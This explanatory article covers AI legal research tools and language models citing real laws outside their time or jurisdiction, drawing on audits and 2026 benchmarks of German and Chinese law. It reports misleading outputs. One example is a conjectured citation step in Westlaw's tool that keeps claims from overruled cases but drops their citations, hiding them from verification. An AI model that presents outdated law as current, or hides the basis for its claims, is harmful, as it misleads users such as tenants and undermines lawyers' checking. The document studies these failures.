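# Real citations applied outside their time or jurisdiction in AI-generated answers

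## What does it mean to apply a real source outside its scope?

AI systems sometimes invent citations when they answer legal, medical and scientific questions. A less familiar error is to use a real source outside its *scope*, the range of dates, places, people or conditions for which its content holds. For example, a system can quote a statute word for word and still mislead its reader, because parliament has since changed the statute or because it belongs to another country. A system is *scope-faithful* if it uses a source only for questions within that source's scope, or tells the reader when the source lies outside it.

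### A tenant's email

German tenancy law provides a simple example, because only one word of the rule was replaced. A tenant whose landlord terminates the lease on a flat can object on grounds of hardship and ask for the tenancy to continue. Section 574b of the German Civil Code (the Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB) used to require the tenant to object "schriftlich" (in writing), which ordinarily meant a letter signed by hand. The *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), the Bundestag's omnibus act to reduce paperwork, replaced that word with "in Textform" (in text form). Text form requires only a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough. The new wording took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the legal publisher Haufe's summary of the rule.

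*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a test question based on this change. A landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant, who cannot find another flat, emails an objection on 20 February. The landlord rejects it because no hand-signed letter has arrived. The tenant is in the right, but two months earlier the law would have required the signed letter.

Suppose an AI system agrees with the landlord that an email is not enough because section 574b requires a written objection, and it quotes the provision. The provision is real and the quotation is accurate, but the answer is wrong because that wording was in force only until 31 December 2024. The harm depends on when the tenant reads the answer. A landlord who has pointed out the right to object can insist on receiving the objection two months before the tenancy ends. Before that deadline, the wrong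 answer leads the tenant to post an unnecessary letter, but after it, the tenant may give up a valid objection already sent by email.

The old rule is easy to find. *Widerspruch gegen die Kündigung und Fortsetzung des Mietverhältnisses (§§ 574ff. BGB)* (Siegmund, 2025), a talk by a presiding judge, describes written form as the current rule and text form as a future one. That was true when she gave the talk in September 2024, but the rule had changed by the time the German tenants' association put the text online in February 2025. The same site also has a paper with the new rule (Weidt, 2025), so a search could return either. Readers of English have a similar problem. One circulating copy of *German Civil Code*, the translation from the official portal Gesetze im Internet, includes amendments only up to August 2021, and the portal warns that its translations may lag behind the German text.

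### Existence, support and scope

Any citation in an AI-generated answer raises three separate questions:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the sentence to which the system attached it?
- Does it govern the case that the user asked about?

A citation is accurate if the source exists and supports the claim, meaning that the cited passage, taken as true, bears the claim out. The old section 574b supports "the tenant must object in writing" about as well as any passage can, but it doesn't govern an email sent in February 2025.

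A real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an audit of commercial legal research products by researchers at Stanford, describes an example. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the first-generation Lexis+ AI cited a real decision written by another judge.

It is useful in practice to check scope separately from support, because answers rarely state the date and place in every sentence. If a claim did state them ("on 20 February 2025 a tenant of a flat in Germany had to object in writing"), a support check would in principle be enough, since the old text does not support that full claim. But the old sentence in section 574b carries no expiry date, so someone who compares it with a claim that omits the date and place will find a perfect match. To catch the error, the checker needs the facts of the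 user's case and the dates of the provision, and neither is in the two texts being compared.

### Kinds of scope

The kind at issue in the tenant's case is *time*. A superseded source is a law, precedent or guideline that a later one has repealed, overruled or replaced. It keeps its old scope, so the earlier wording of section 574b is still the right text for an objection that a tenant emailed in November 2024.

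*Jurisdiction* limits a source to a country, a state or a court's territory. *Hallucination-Free?* includes a query about whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit (one of the regions of the US federal appeals courts) requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard. A ruling from another circuit would not bind a court in the Sixth, even if it were recent and addressed the same question. A court's rank also matters, because an appeals court's view overrides that of a trial court below it.

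A mismatch in *population or conditions* is easier to overlook, because the source can come from the right place and year. Siegmund explains that a tenant has no right to object if the landlord also had grounds for immediate termination. So even the current section 574b may be irrelevant to a tenant far behind with the rent. In medicine, the usual condition is the kind of patient. A trial in adults can establish the dose for adults without establishing the dose for a child.

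*Evidential status* is the difference between a preliminary finding and a settled one. A small early trial may report an effect accurately, but an answer that presents the effect as established takes the trial outside its scope. A rough counterpart in law is a bill that has not been passed. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rechts der Wohn- und Geschäftsraummiete* (2026), a government bill of July 2026, would allow tenants, once per tenancy, to undo an ordinary termination for unpaid rent by paying what they owe within a grace period. In mid-October 2026 the bill was still in committee, where experts disagreed about it, according to the Bundestag's *Pro und Contra zu geplanten Neuregelungen im Mietrecht* (2026). An answer that told a tenant in arrears to rely on the bill would cite a real official document accurately but would treat a proposal as law. This case is better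 treated separately from errors of time because the bill may change or fail before it comes into force.

Other boundaries are also unclear, and existing labels don't follow them. The category "inapplicable authority" in *Hallucination-Free?* includes documents from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court, as well as overruled cases. Preliminary evidence doesn't clearly fit this category, which is understandable in a study of legal research.

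### Why the newest version can be the wrong one

Telling a model to use the latest law would correct the answer in the tenant's case but cause errors in others, because new law ordinarily applies only to what happens after it takes effect. Lawyers call this principle non-retroactivity. The *governing date* determines which version of a rule applies. It is often the date of the events, even when somebody asks about them much later.

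Two more test questions from Prior and colleagues show the effect. In the first, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is on duty. The order was unlawful. Since 24 August 2017 the police have been able to order such samples themselves for certain traffic offences, so anyone who applies today's text wrongly treats the order as lawful. In the second, an auditor negligently approved false accounts in March 2020 and cost an unlisted company 1.2 million euros. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at 1 million euros. Under the present cap of 1.5 million for such companies, the company would recover its full loss.

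The date of the events is not always enough to determine which rule applies, because legislators can also write special rules for the changeover. The act that changed section 574b also relaxed the form required for long commercial leases from written form to text form. For existing commercial leases, however, the Bundestag kept the old requirement for another year, unless the parties amended the lease in the meantime. The new rule reached all of these older leases only on 2 January 2026 (Arnold, 2024, *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete*). Existing farm leases got eighteen months, which works out to the start of July 2026. In the spring of 2025, text form was therefore enough for a tenant's objection and for a new shop lease, while an unamended shop lease from 2023 remained under the old rule.

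Another change in the same act does apply to older documents. It cut the time businesses must keep invoices from ten years to eight, including for every invoice whose retention period was still running. An invoice from 2018 therefore falls under the 2025 rule, and a system that always applied the law in force at the time of the facts would get the retention period wrong.

The 2026 tenancy bill now before the Bundestag would use different dates to decide which law applies, depending on the rule. For furnished lettings, it would be the date of the contract. For the simplified rent increase after building work, it would be the date the landlord announced the work. For a termination over unpaid rent, it would be the date of the tenant's breach. Anyone answering a tenancy question would therefore need to know which rule is at issue before they could tell which date matters.

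Prior and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can apply the wrong version of a law. "Post-cutoff staleness" means applying a superseded rule after an amendment that came too late for the model's training. "Recency bias", called *newer-law bias* here, means preferring the newer text where the older one governs. Their evidence for staleness is strong. Without access to documents, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 seldom applied the right version of a recently amended provision. But their evidence for newer-law bias is mixed. Because the first error favors the older text and the second favors the newer, correcting one can make the other worse.

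### When citing an out-of-scope source is fine

Lawyers often cite law that is no longer in force, for good reasons. An explanation of why section 574b changed has to quote the old wording. A court with no binding precedent on a question may look at a decision from another state. Lawyers call such a decision persuasive authority, meaning the court may follow it but has no duty to. A doctor might similarly consult a foreign guideline where no local one exists.

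A label makes these uses proper. WIPO Lex's *Civil Code (as amended up to Act of July 20, 2017), Germany* (2017), an entry in an international database of laws, shows the heading "Superseded Text" above the old code and links to the latest version. An AI system could do the same in one sentence: "Until 31 December 2024 section 574b required a written objection; since then text form has been enough." The label has to be specific, because a tenant who reads only that laws may change won't know that section 574b has changed.

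A blanket ban on out-of-scope sources would therefore penalise some good answers. The graders for *Hallucination-Free?* counted a citation to an overruled case as an error, but the paper acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that such a case might still help a lawyer start researching a question.

### Where the sources come from, and two senses of "grounded"

A language model working *closed-book* answers from what it learned in training, without fetching documents. Its training data ends at a *training cutoff*. If the cutoff is in early 2024, the data cannot include the Bundestag's change to section 574b that September. If the cutoff is at the end of that year, the data may include an announcement of the new rule, along with far more text containing the old one.

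The standard remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The system searches a collection for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. Whoever runs the system can update the collection without retraining the model. The search is the weak point here, because most retrieval systems rank documents by how similar their text is to the query. The two versions of the sentence in section 574b would get nearly the same score, which helps little in determining which was in force on 20 February 2025.

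American lawyers have an older tool for part of this problem, the *citator*, which records whether later decisions have overruled or questioned a case. The best known are KeyCite, on the research platform Westlaw, and Shepard's, on LexisNexis. A red flag in KeyCite means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point, and the reader still has to find out which. A clean record can also mislead. *Hallucination-Free?* describes an answer on abortion law that cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case with a positive Shepard's symbol. The answer relied on a passage in *Reynolds* describing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled. A lawyer who checked only the status of *Reynolds* would have missed this. For statutes, the corresponding tool is a dated version history, which can be hard to find. Germany has no authoritative public database of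 past consolidated statutes in machine-readable form, so Prior and colleagues took theirs from a privately run website.

People who build and sell RAG systems like to describe the answers as "grounded", a word with two meanings. Computer scientists use it for answers that are faithful to the retrieved documents, even if those documents are irrelevant or wrong. *Hallucination-Free?* uses it in what it calls the legal sense, for answers that rest on the governing authority. If the search step returns cases from the wrong jurisdiction and the model cites them faithfully, a computer scientist can call the answer grounded, while the audit's graders would call it "misgrounded". Likewise, if a system retrieved Siegmund's talk and told the tenant in February 2025 to write a letter, its answer would be grounded only in the computer scientists' sense.

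LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* found that this claim could be true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. A real document may still fail to support the answer, or may not apply to the time or jurisdiction in question. The products the paper tested in spring 2024 all supplied sources with their answers, but they gave false or misgrounded responses to between 17% and 33% of its queries.

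The legal sense is closer to what a user needs, but as a measure it combines different errors. "Misgrounded" covers both sources the model misread and sources that do not apply. *Hallucination-Free?* illustrates the label with a citation of *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. A citation of a case that another court had since overruled would get the same label. The graders also assessed groundedness only for factually correct answers. They would have labeled the bad advice to the tenant "incorrect", without recording that the reason was an outdated but accurately quoted provision. To recover that information, the researchers had to sort the errors by likely cause afterward, and inapplicable authority was one of the four causes they counted.

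## How often do legal research products cite authority that does not apply?

In the 2024 Stanford audit, *Hallucination-Free?*, inapplicable authority contributed to bad answers on roughly 6% to 8% of queries, depending on the product. The audit does not report this range, which is derived from two sets of its published figures. The range depends heavily on how the researchers chose the queries and what they counted as inapplicable. The products have also changed a good deal since the audit.

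### How the audit worked

The researchers assembled 202 legal queries and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running them, so that they could not later select only the questions the products answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice material. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the year of a decision. The remaining 70 depended on jurisdiction or date.

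Those 70 queries come closer than any others in the audit to testing scope. Thirty were based on questions that the US Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019, and tested whether a system could state the resulting legal standard. Others asked about local rules of particular federal trial courts that differ from the national rules. One of these asked how many days' notice a party in the Southern District of Indiana must give the other parties before serving a subpoena on someone outside the case. Ten asked for one circuit's law on an issue that divides the circuits. Another ten concerned points that a recent circuit ruling had changed, such as whether a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit can sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act.

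Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search large collections of cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also owns Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. All three tools use RAG and provide sources. For comparison, the researchers gave the same queries to GPT-4 (the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo) without retrieval and told it to cite cases. They tested Westlaw's tool last, in late May 2024, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access and granted it only after the first results came out.

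*Hallucination-Free?*, in its published version, reports that people graded every answer because automatic grading would not have worked, partly because the reason for an error was often not in the cited document. For example, a later case had superseded it, or the law had changed. Three graders shared the work, and a fourth regraded 48 answers without seeing the first labels, agreeing with them 85.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from chance. They got 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%. This kappa applies to the final label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated), not to the later sorting of errors by cause, which involved more guesswork.

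### Shares of errors and shares of answers

This audit counts an answer as "hallucinated" if it is false or misgrounded, so the label covers accurate citations of law no longer in force as well as fabrications. By that standard, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of queries, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. GPT-4 did so on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review of tests of legal AI. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it refused to answer or gave no sources on 62% of queries.

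The researchers then compared the hallucinated answers with the documents that each product had retrieved, and noted the likely causes. Inapplicable authority was a cause in 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 23% of Westlaw's and 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's. These are shares of the hallucinated answers only. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of queries, so inapplicable authority was a cause of hallucination in about 6% of its queries.

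| Product (spring 2024) | Hallucinated, share of all queries | Inapplicable authority, share of hallucinations | Inapplicable authority, share of all queries | Inapplicable authority, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 38% | 6% | 8% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 23% | 8% | 10% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | 34% | 6% | 15% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the final one excludes queries on which a product refused or gave no sources. The ranking changes with the denominator. Lexis+ AI looks worst by share of errors, Westlaw by share of queries, and Ask Practical Law AI by share of complete answers. Westlaw's share of errors is low mainly because its tool made many other mistakes. Reasoning errors, such as reporting the opposite of what a court held, appeared in 61% of its hallucinations. None of these rankings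 deserves much weight, because each product had only about 12 to 15 answers in this category.

The 6% to 8% also includes errors unrelated to time or place, such as applying the wrong statute. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court. The error in a single answer could also have several causes, which the researchers had to infer because they could see which documents a product retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

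The researchers also made the queries hard on purpose. More than a third depended on jurisdiction or date, and only the vendors know how that share compares with what lawyers ask. The researchers state that their rates are not estimates for legal AI use in general. A hard test is reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out whether RAG had solved the problem, as vendors suggested in their marketing.

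The products hallucinated only slightly more often on the 70 jurisdiction- and time-specific queries than on general research questions, so being careful only with questions about circuit splits and new rulings is not enough. The products also handled some changes in the law well. When asked whether a six-year time limit applied to certain whistleblower retaliation suits, Lexis+ AI explained that the premise was mistaken and cited the statute as Congress had since amended it.

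### Two overruled rules

Two answers from Lexis+ AI show that some of these errors are easier to catch than others. The first is the abortion answer that cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* for its description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. *Casey* set the "undue burden" standard for state abortion rules, and the Supreme Court overturned it in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health* in 2022. The percentages above exclude this answer because the researchers ran the query as a trial before they built the benchmark.

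*Reynolds* passes every check because the citator tracks the status of the case, not of each rule the court recounts. The link goes to *Reynolds*, so to notice the problem, the reader would have to know about *Dobbs* or think to look up *Casey*.

The second answer concerns car searches in California. Lexis+ AI wrote that if a driver cannot produce identification, officers may search places in the vehicle where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It named *Arturo D.* as the case that upheld such a search, and attached a citation to *People v. Lopez*. But *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

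Here, a reader who opens the cited case, *Lopez*, and reads as far as the court's conclusion will see that the court rejected the rule. *Lopez* therefore contradicts the claim, so the citation fails on support as well as scope. The court had to describe the rule to reject it, so a hurried check could find wording close to the answer's and miss the contradiction. The citator would not help much either, because *Lopez* is the newer case and is still in force.

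Ask Practical Law AI made a mistake about *Casey* that a reader could catch by checking the cited sources. The answer it gave the researchers applied the undue burden standard to state regulation of abortion before viability, and cited three practice guides. All three discuss the reversal of *Casey*, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Lexis+ AI similarly presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as in force, citing *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck it down.

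The tally of causes does not distinguish errors like *Reynolds* from errors like *Lopez*. Some of the 6% to 8% consists of answers that a thorough reading of the cited source would expose, which matters for anyone using that figure to estimate what citation checks miss.

Other answers misjudged which court's decision controlled. Lexis+ AI said the Eleventh Circuit had not settled the standard for proving retaliation under the Family and Medical Leave Act. It cited a circuit decision, *Lapham v. Walgreen*, for one view and two trial court rulings for another. All the cases are real, but *Lapham* is the most recent and the controlling authority, so the conflict no longer existed. Westlaw's tool claimed that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which is impossible, and the Nebraska court had not cited the Supreme Court's decision.

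### Westlaw's missing citations

In their sample, the graders never saw Westlaw's tool cite a case with a red flag from KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. But in numerous answers, it stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without any citation.

One query concerned the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, also decide related legal claims. Westlaw's tool gave the rule correctly, with a citation. It then added, without a citation, an exception for cases in which the facts behind the equitable claim "fail of establishment". The researchers found the phrase in one of the search results listed below the answer, a 2003 decision of a Missouri appeals court. The Missouri Supreme Court overruled that decision on this issue in 2004.

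They suspect this happens because the model first writes its answer from the retrieved documents, including overruled cases, and a second step then adds citations but leaves out any case with a red flag. The answer would therefore keep a sentence based on a flagged case without citing the case. This is conjecture, since Thomson Reuters publishes little about the product's design and a sentence can lack a citation for other reasons, but it fits both observations.

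If the conjecture is right, the filter only makes the answer look more current. Anyone who scored the product on whether its citations were still good law would have found nothing wrong in the labeled sample. A flagged citation would serve the reader better because it would at least carry a warning. *Hallucination-Free?* says the practice "impedes verification of the claims most likely to be false". A measure of scope-faithfulness therefore also has to examine an answer's uncited sentences.

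### What later tests measure

These results describe products from the first half of 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research appeared to run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. By February 2026, Thomson Reuters was advertising a different kind of product, Westlaw Advantage Canada with "Deep Research", an AI agent for legal research (*CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider*, 2026).

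Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran the most relevant later test, *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it gave 200 questions from US law firms to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. The human evaluators did not know which participant had written each answer. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, and the legal products also averaged 80%.

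The overall score combines accuracy (50%), authoritativeness (40%) and presentation (10%). Evaluators marked authoritativeness from 0 to 3, and that mark covers jurisdiction and currency, which have no separate scores. An answer earned 2 points if its citations were relevant but weaker than those in the reference answer. Under the rubric, weaker citations include a lower court's ruling where a higher court had also ruled, authority from a non-binding jurisdiction, a bill that had not passed, and law that a legislature had since amended or superseded.

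So an answer that reached the right conclusion but cited a superseded statute could lose only one point out of three. With full marks elsewhere, it would score 87%, the same as an answer that cited a somewhat junior court. This is partly reasonable, because an old statute can lead a lawyer to the new one. If the old law led to a wrong conclusion, the answer would also lose accuracy points. But no one can tell from the published scores how many answers used outdated or foreign law.

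The test also made it easier to identify the jurisdiction than it is in practice. Because some products let users filter by jurisdiction, each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law to answer this question," so the system did not have to work out whose law applied. Two of these instructions mistakenly named the wrong jurisdiction. Vals AI reran one question and discarded the other. It reported that on the discarded question, three of the four AI products and the lawyers noticed the error and answered under the right law. This is encouraging, but it is only one question.

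Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that required the law of more than one jurisdiction than on the rest. ChatGPT was the only participant that did no worse on them. These questions test whether a system can cover several jurisdictions at once, so a system could score badly by leaving out states, without ever applying one state's law in another.

The results hint at a similar problem with out-of-date sources. ChatGPT scored lower than the legal products on authoritativeness in every category except the one that required the most recent information. Vals AI notes that ChatGPT searches the open web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. This makes their sources more reliable but possibly less up to date.

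One sample question shows how hard it is to grade whether an answer is current. The question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, correct as of March 2025, was three: Colorado, Maryland and New York. But Colorado's repeal of its requirement took effect on 1 July, and Vals AI collected the answers during the first three weeks of July. ChatGPT named two states with laws in force, which was correct by then, though it cited only an article. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado.

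Part of the Stanford audit's answer key is also out of date. One answer from Ask Practical Law AI was that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The graders marked this as a hallucination because, according to the cited guide, the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on possession in 2023. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so the same answer would now be broadly correct. Anyone rerunning the audit would first have to update the key.

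Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing from the 2025 results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public, which the study's terms allowed. The published scores therefore come only from companies that were willing to release them, and they include no successor to the products in the Stanford audit.

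LLRX also describes a randomized trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which 127 law students did legal tasks with or without AI in late 2024. Students who used Vincent AI, a RAG-based research product, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. LLRX gives only an overall rate, so this result also does not show how many of the remaining errors involved real law from the wrong time or place.

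### Outdated law in court decisions

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on false material from an AI system. It contained 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. A news report the following month, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), put the number at 1,600, from 35 countries.

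That total covers every kind of error, and most of the entries involve invented cases. Charlotin's "Outdated Advice" category includes a label for repealed law. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the classification also covers reliance on cases that courts have overturned. The category looks small. In a run of 50 consecutive entries that Charlotin dates between 4 and 17 November 2025, 39 are labelled as containing fabricated material and two as relying on repealed law. If that run were typical, the list of May 2026 would contain about 60 decisions involving repealed law, but two entries are too few for a reliable estimate.

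One of the two is *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, from the federal trial court in Colorado. A lawyer's filing contained four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and one reference to repealed law. The court imposed a $3,000 fine and later added $25,000 in costs. In the other, before a Québec tribunal, a person without a lawyer misquoted and misrepresented legal provisions and relied on a repealed one. The other errors in both filings may have prompted the scrutiny that exposed the outdated law, though two cases cannot establish that.

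A list like this cannot yield a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written legal research. The count of errors is also incomplete. An error is counted only if an opponent or a judge notices it, the court connects it to AI and writes about it in more than a passing remark, and Charlotin finds the decision or someone reports it to him. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian likewise notes that the only visible instances are those in which someone got caught and the court reported it. Even the visible ones are hard to count. In early June 2026 the librarian found 1,058 American decisions in Charlotin's data, 889 with a warning notice on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

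This filter probably excludes citations to outdated law more often than fabricated ones. A clerk who searches for an invented case won't find it, which immediately suggests AI. A repealed statute does turn up in a search, and lawyers were citing repealed statutes long before chatbots existed, so a judge who notices one has little reason to mention AI.

The systems that courts and publishers are building may reinforce the difference. Lexis plans to tell readers what kind of hallucination a decision discusses. A company representative told UNC Law Library that the four kinds are fictional citations, case names, quotations and holdings. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include a verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who accurately quoted a repealed statute could satisfy that wording.

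## Do models use the version of the law in force on the relevant date?

Models answering from memory often use the wrong version of the law, either one that has since been replaced or one that was not yet in force. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite articles of Chinese criminal and procedural law as they stood in a particular year, and scored how closely the text matched the official wording. The test covered 13 versions from 2000 to 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, which the researchers place near the end of the models' training data, and worse on both older and newer ones. The same model could therefore make both kinds of error.

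Users need a model to choose the right version of a provision for their case, which is harder to score than whether it can recite the provision. Two studies from 2026 test this choice. The German study gives the clearest evidence of models applying repealed law, and the Chinese study gives the clearest evidence of models applying new law to facts that predate it.

### 312 questions about German statutes

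The tenant's emailed objection under section 574b is one of 312 test questions that Prior and colleagues published in May 2026. They took successive versions of provisions from six federal statutes, including the Civil Code, the Fiscal Code and the Code of Criminal Procedure. From these, the language model Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote cases whose answers were meant to depend on the version. Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and kept fewer than half. They rejected drafts in which the amendment was only editorial, the model answer contained legal errors, or the result was the same under either version.

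The retained questions include 115 about amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, too late for the models tested on them to have learned. The other 197 describe events that predate an amendment, so applying the current text gives the wrong answer. The model has to infer from a date in the story that the earlier version applies. The answer depends on one provision in 113 of these questions and on several together in the other 84.

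Each model answered the questions in four settings: closed-book, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval from a database of dated statutes. Both kinds of retrieval first extract the date from the question with a simple text pattern and discard every version not in force on that date. The model then names the statute that probably applies. One kind of retrieval fetches the passages most similar to the question, and the other lets the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents. In both, the model answers from the full text of the selected provisions.

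A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave each answer separate marks from 0 to 1 for its outcome, its reasoning, its legal basis (whether it identified the right provisions) and the version of the law it applied. The systems wrote their answers in prose, and the judge did not check citations as such. The table shows the share of answers with full marks for the outcome, followed by the share with full marks for the version. The last column covers the variant that searches by similarity.

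| Model and questions | Closed-book | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendments | 40.0% / 13.9% | 47.0% / 16.5% | 83.5% / 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendments | 24.3% / 5.2% | 63.5% / 55.7% | 87.0% / 70.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, older law, one provision | 49.6% / 34.5% | 46.9% / 45.1% | 72.6% / 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older law, one provision | 35.4% / 15.0% | 63.7% / 62.8% | 78.8% / 73.5% |
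| DeepSeek v3.2, older law, one provision | 37.2% / 12.4% | 39.8% / 15.0% | 50.4% / 47.8% |

In the first row, closed-book ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right in 46 of 115 cases but earned full marks for the version in only 16, so at least 30 answers reached the right result without fully applying the right version. Many of the questions have two possible answers, such as valid or invalid, and Prior and colleagues point out that guessing would get half of those right. A model that treated email as always having satisfied section 574b would get the tenant's case right without accounting for the amendment. None of ChatGPT-5.1's closed-book answers earned full marks for reasoning, and the model never declined to answer.

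One way around this is to ask for something harder to guess. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a benchmark on French tax law, includes a question about the standard corporate tax rate for fiscal years opening on or after 1 January 2018. It scores the answer by checking the article, the exact figure and the version that the system retrieved.

A low version mark does not prove that the model relied on repealed text. An answer that names no provision, or the wrong one, might also lose marks, and only 3.5% of ChatGPT-5.1's closed-book answers had a fully correct legal basis. Refusals lower the scores too, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions in the closed-book setting. Declining was arguably right, since the prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and this setting provided none.

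Web search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 a great deal but ChatGPT-5.1 only a little, which makes it hard to generalize about whether web search solves the problem. Each model chose whether to search, and Prior and colleagues do not report how often each one did.

Date-filtered retrieval did better on both recent amendments and older law, though DeepSeek v3.2 still earned full version marks on fewer than half of the single-provision questions. When the researchers removed the filter for a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially, but they give no figure. The test suits the filter because the questions state a date, which normally determines the version that applies. A filter set to the date of the facts could fetch the wrong version when the treatment depends on transitional rules, as it does for an old shop lease or an invoice from 2018.

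All of these figures depend on the model judge. To validate it, a legal expert independently scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. The two sets of marks correlated at 0.853 and differed by 0.123 on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.751 overall, with the highest agreement on outcomes (0.860) and the lowest on legal basis (0.549). The paper gives no separate kappa for the version mark, but it must fall between those two. Agreement was also lower for closed-book and web-search answers (0.593 to 0.639) than for answers with date-filtered retrieval (0.733 to 0.805), so the version marks are probably least reliable in the settings where they are lowest. Judge error is unlikely to explain the gap between 13.9% and 74.8%, but the gap between 13.9% and 16.5% is only three answers, so it isn't evidence of a difference.

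### Chinese judgments before and after the Civil Code

The German questions are synthetic, but *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses real disputes from China. In 2021 a new Civil Code replaced China's separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and other areas of private law, but courts still apply the old statutes to many events before that date. The paper's benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the old statutes and half citing the Code.

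TALD-Bench tests whether a model can list the provisions that apply to a case without consulting any documents. The model is given the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and does not have to decide who should win.

The reference labels are the provisions that the court cited. Let $y_i$ be the version of provision $i$ that the court applied and $\hat{y}_i$ the version that the model selected, with $-1$ meaning that the provision was not selected at all. The score for a case is

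$$\text{TALD}(\hat{\mathbf{y}};\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i \neq -1)}{|\{i : y_i \neq -1 \text{ or } \hat{y}_i \neq -1\}|}.$$

The numerator counts the provisions that the model and the court both selected in the same version. The denominator counts every provision that either of them selected. Suppose the court applied three provisions of the old Contract Law. The model lists two of them correctly, gives the third in its Civil Code version and adds one that the court did not use. It scores 2/4, or 0.5. If it had found all three but cited each in its Civil Code version, it would have scored zero. An average of 0.70 therefore measures overlap with the court's selections, not the percentage of cases the model got right.

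Huang and colleagues tested nine models in their reasoning modes on four random samples of 100 cases from each half of the judgments. Every model scored more than 0.70 when the Code governed, but none reached 0.25 when the old statutes did. GPT-5.4 had the best old-law score, 0.237, and scored 0.701 on new-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.014 on old-law cases and 0.820 on new-law cases.

The researchers also sorted the errors by direction, weighting them so that cases with many citations did not dominate. Missing an old statute and citing the Code instead made up 69% to 94% of the errors, depending on the model. The reverse error made up at most 14%. Because of this newer-law bias, the high new-law scores are weak evidence that the models' answers depend on the relevant date. A program that always cited the Code could do well on the new-law half of the benchmark but would score zero on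 the old-law half, and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this pattern.

The limit of 0.25 no longer holds for more recent models. In a supplementary test, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.41 on old-law cases and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.32. Every configuration still did better on new-law cases. In some model families, though, gains on old law came with losses on new law:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
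|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | 0.41 | 0.68 |
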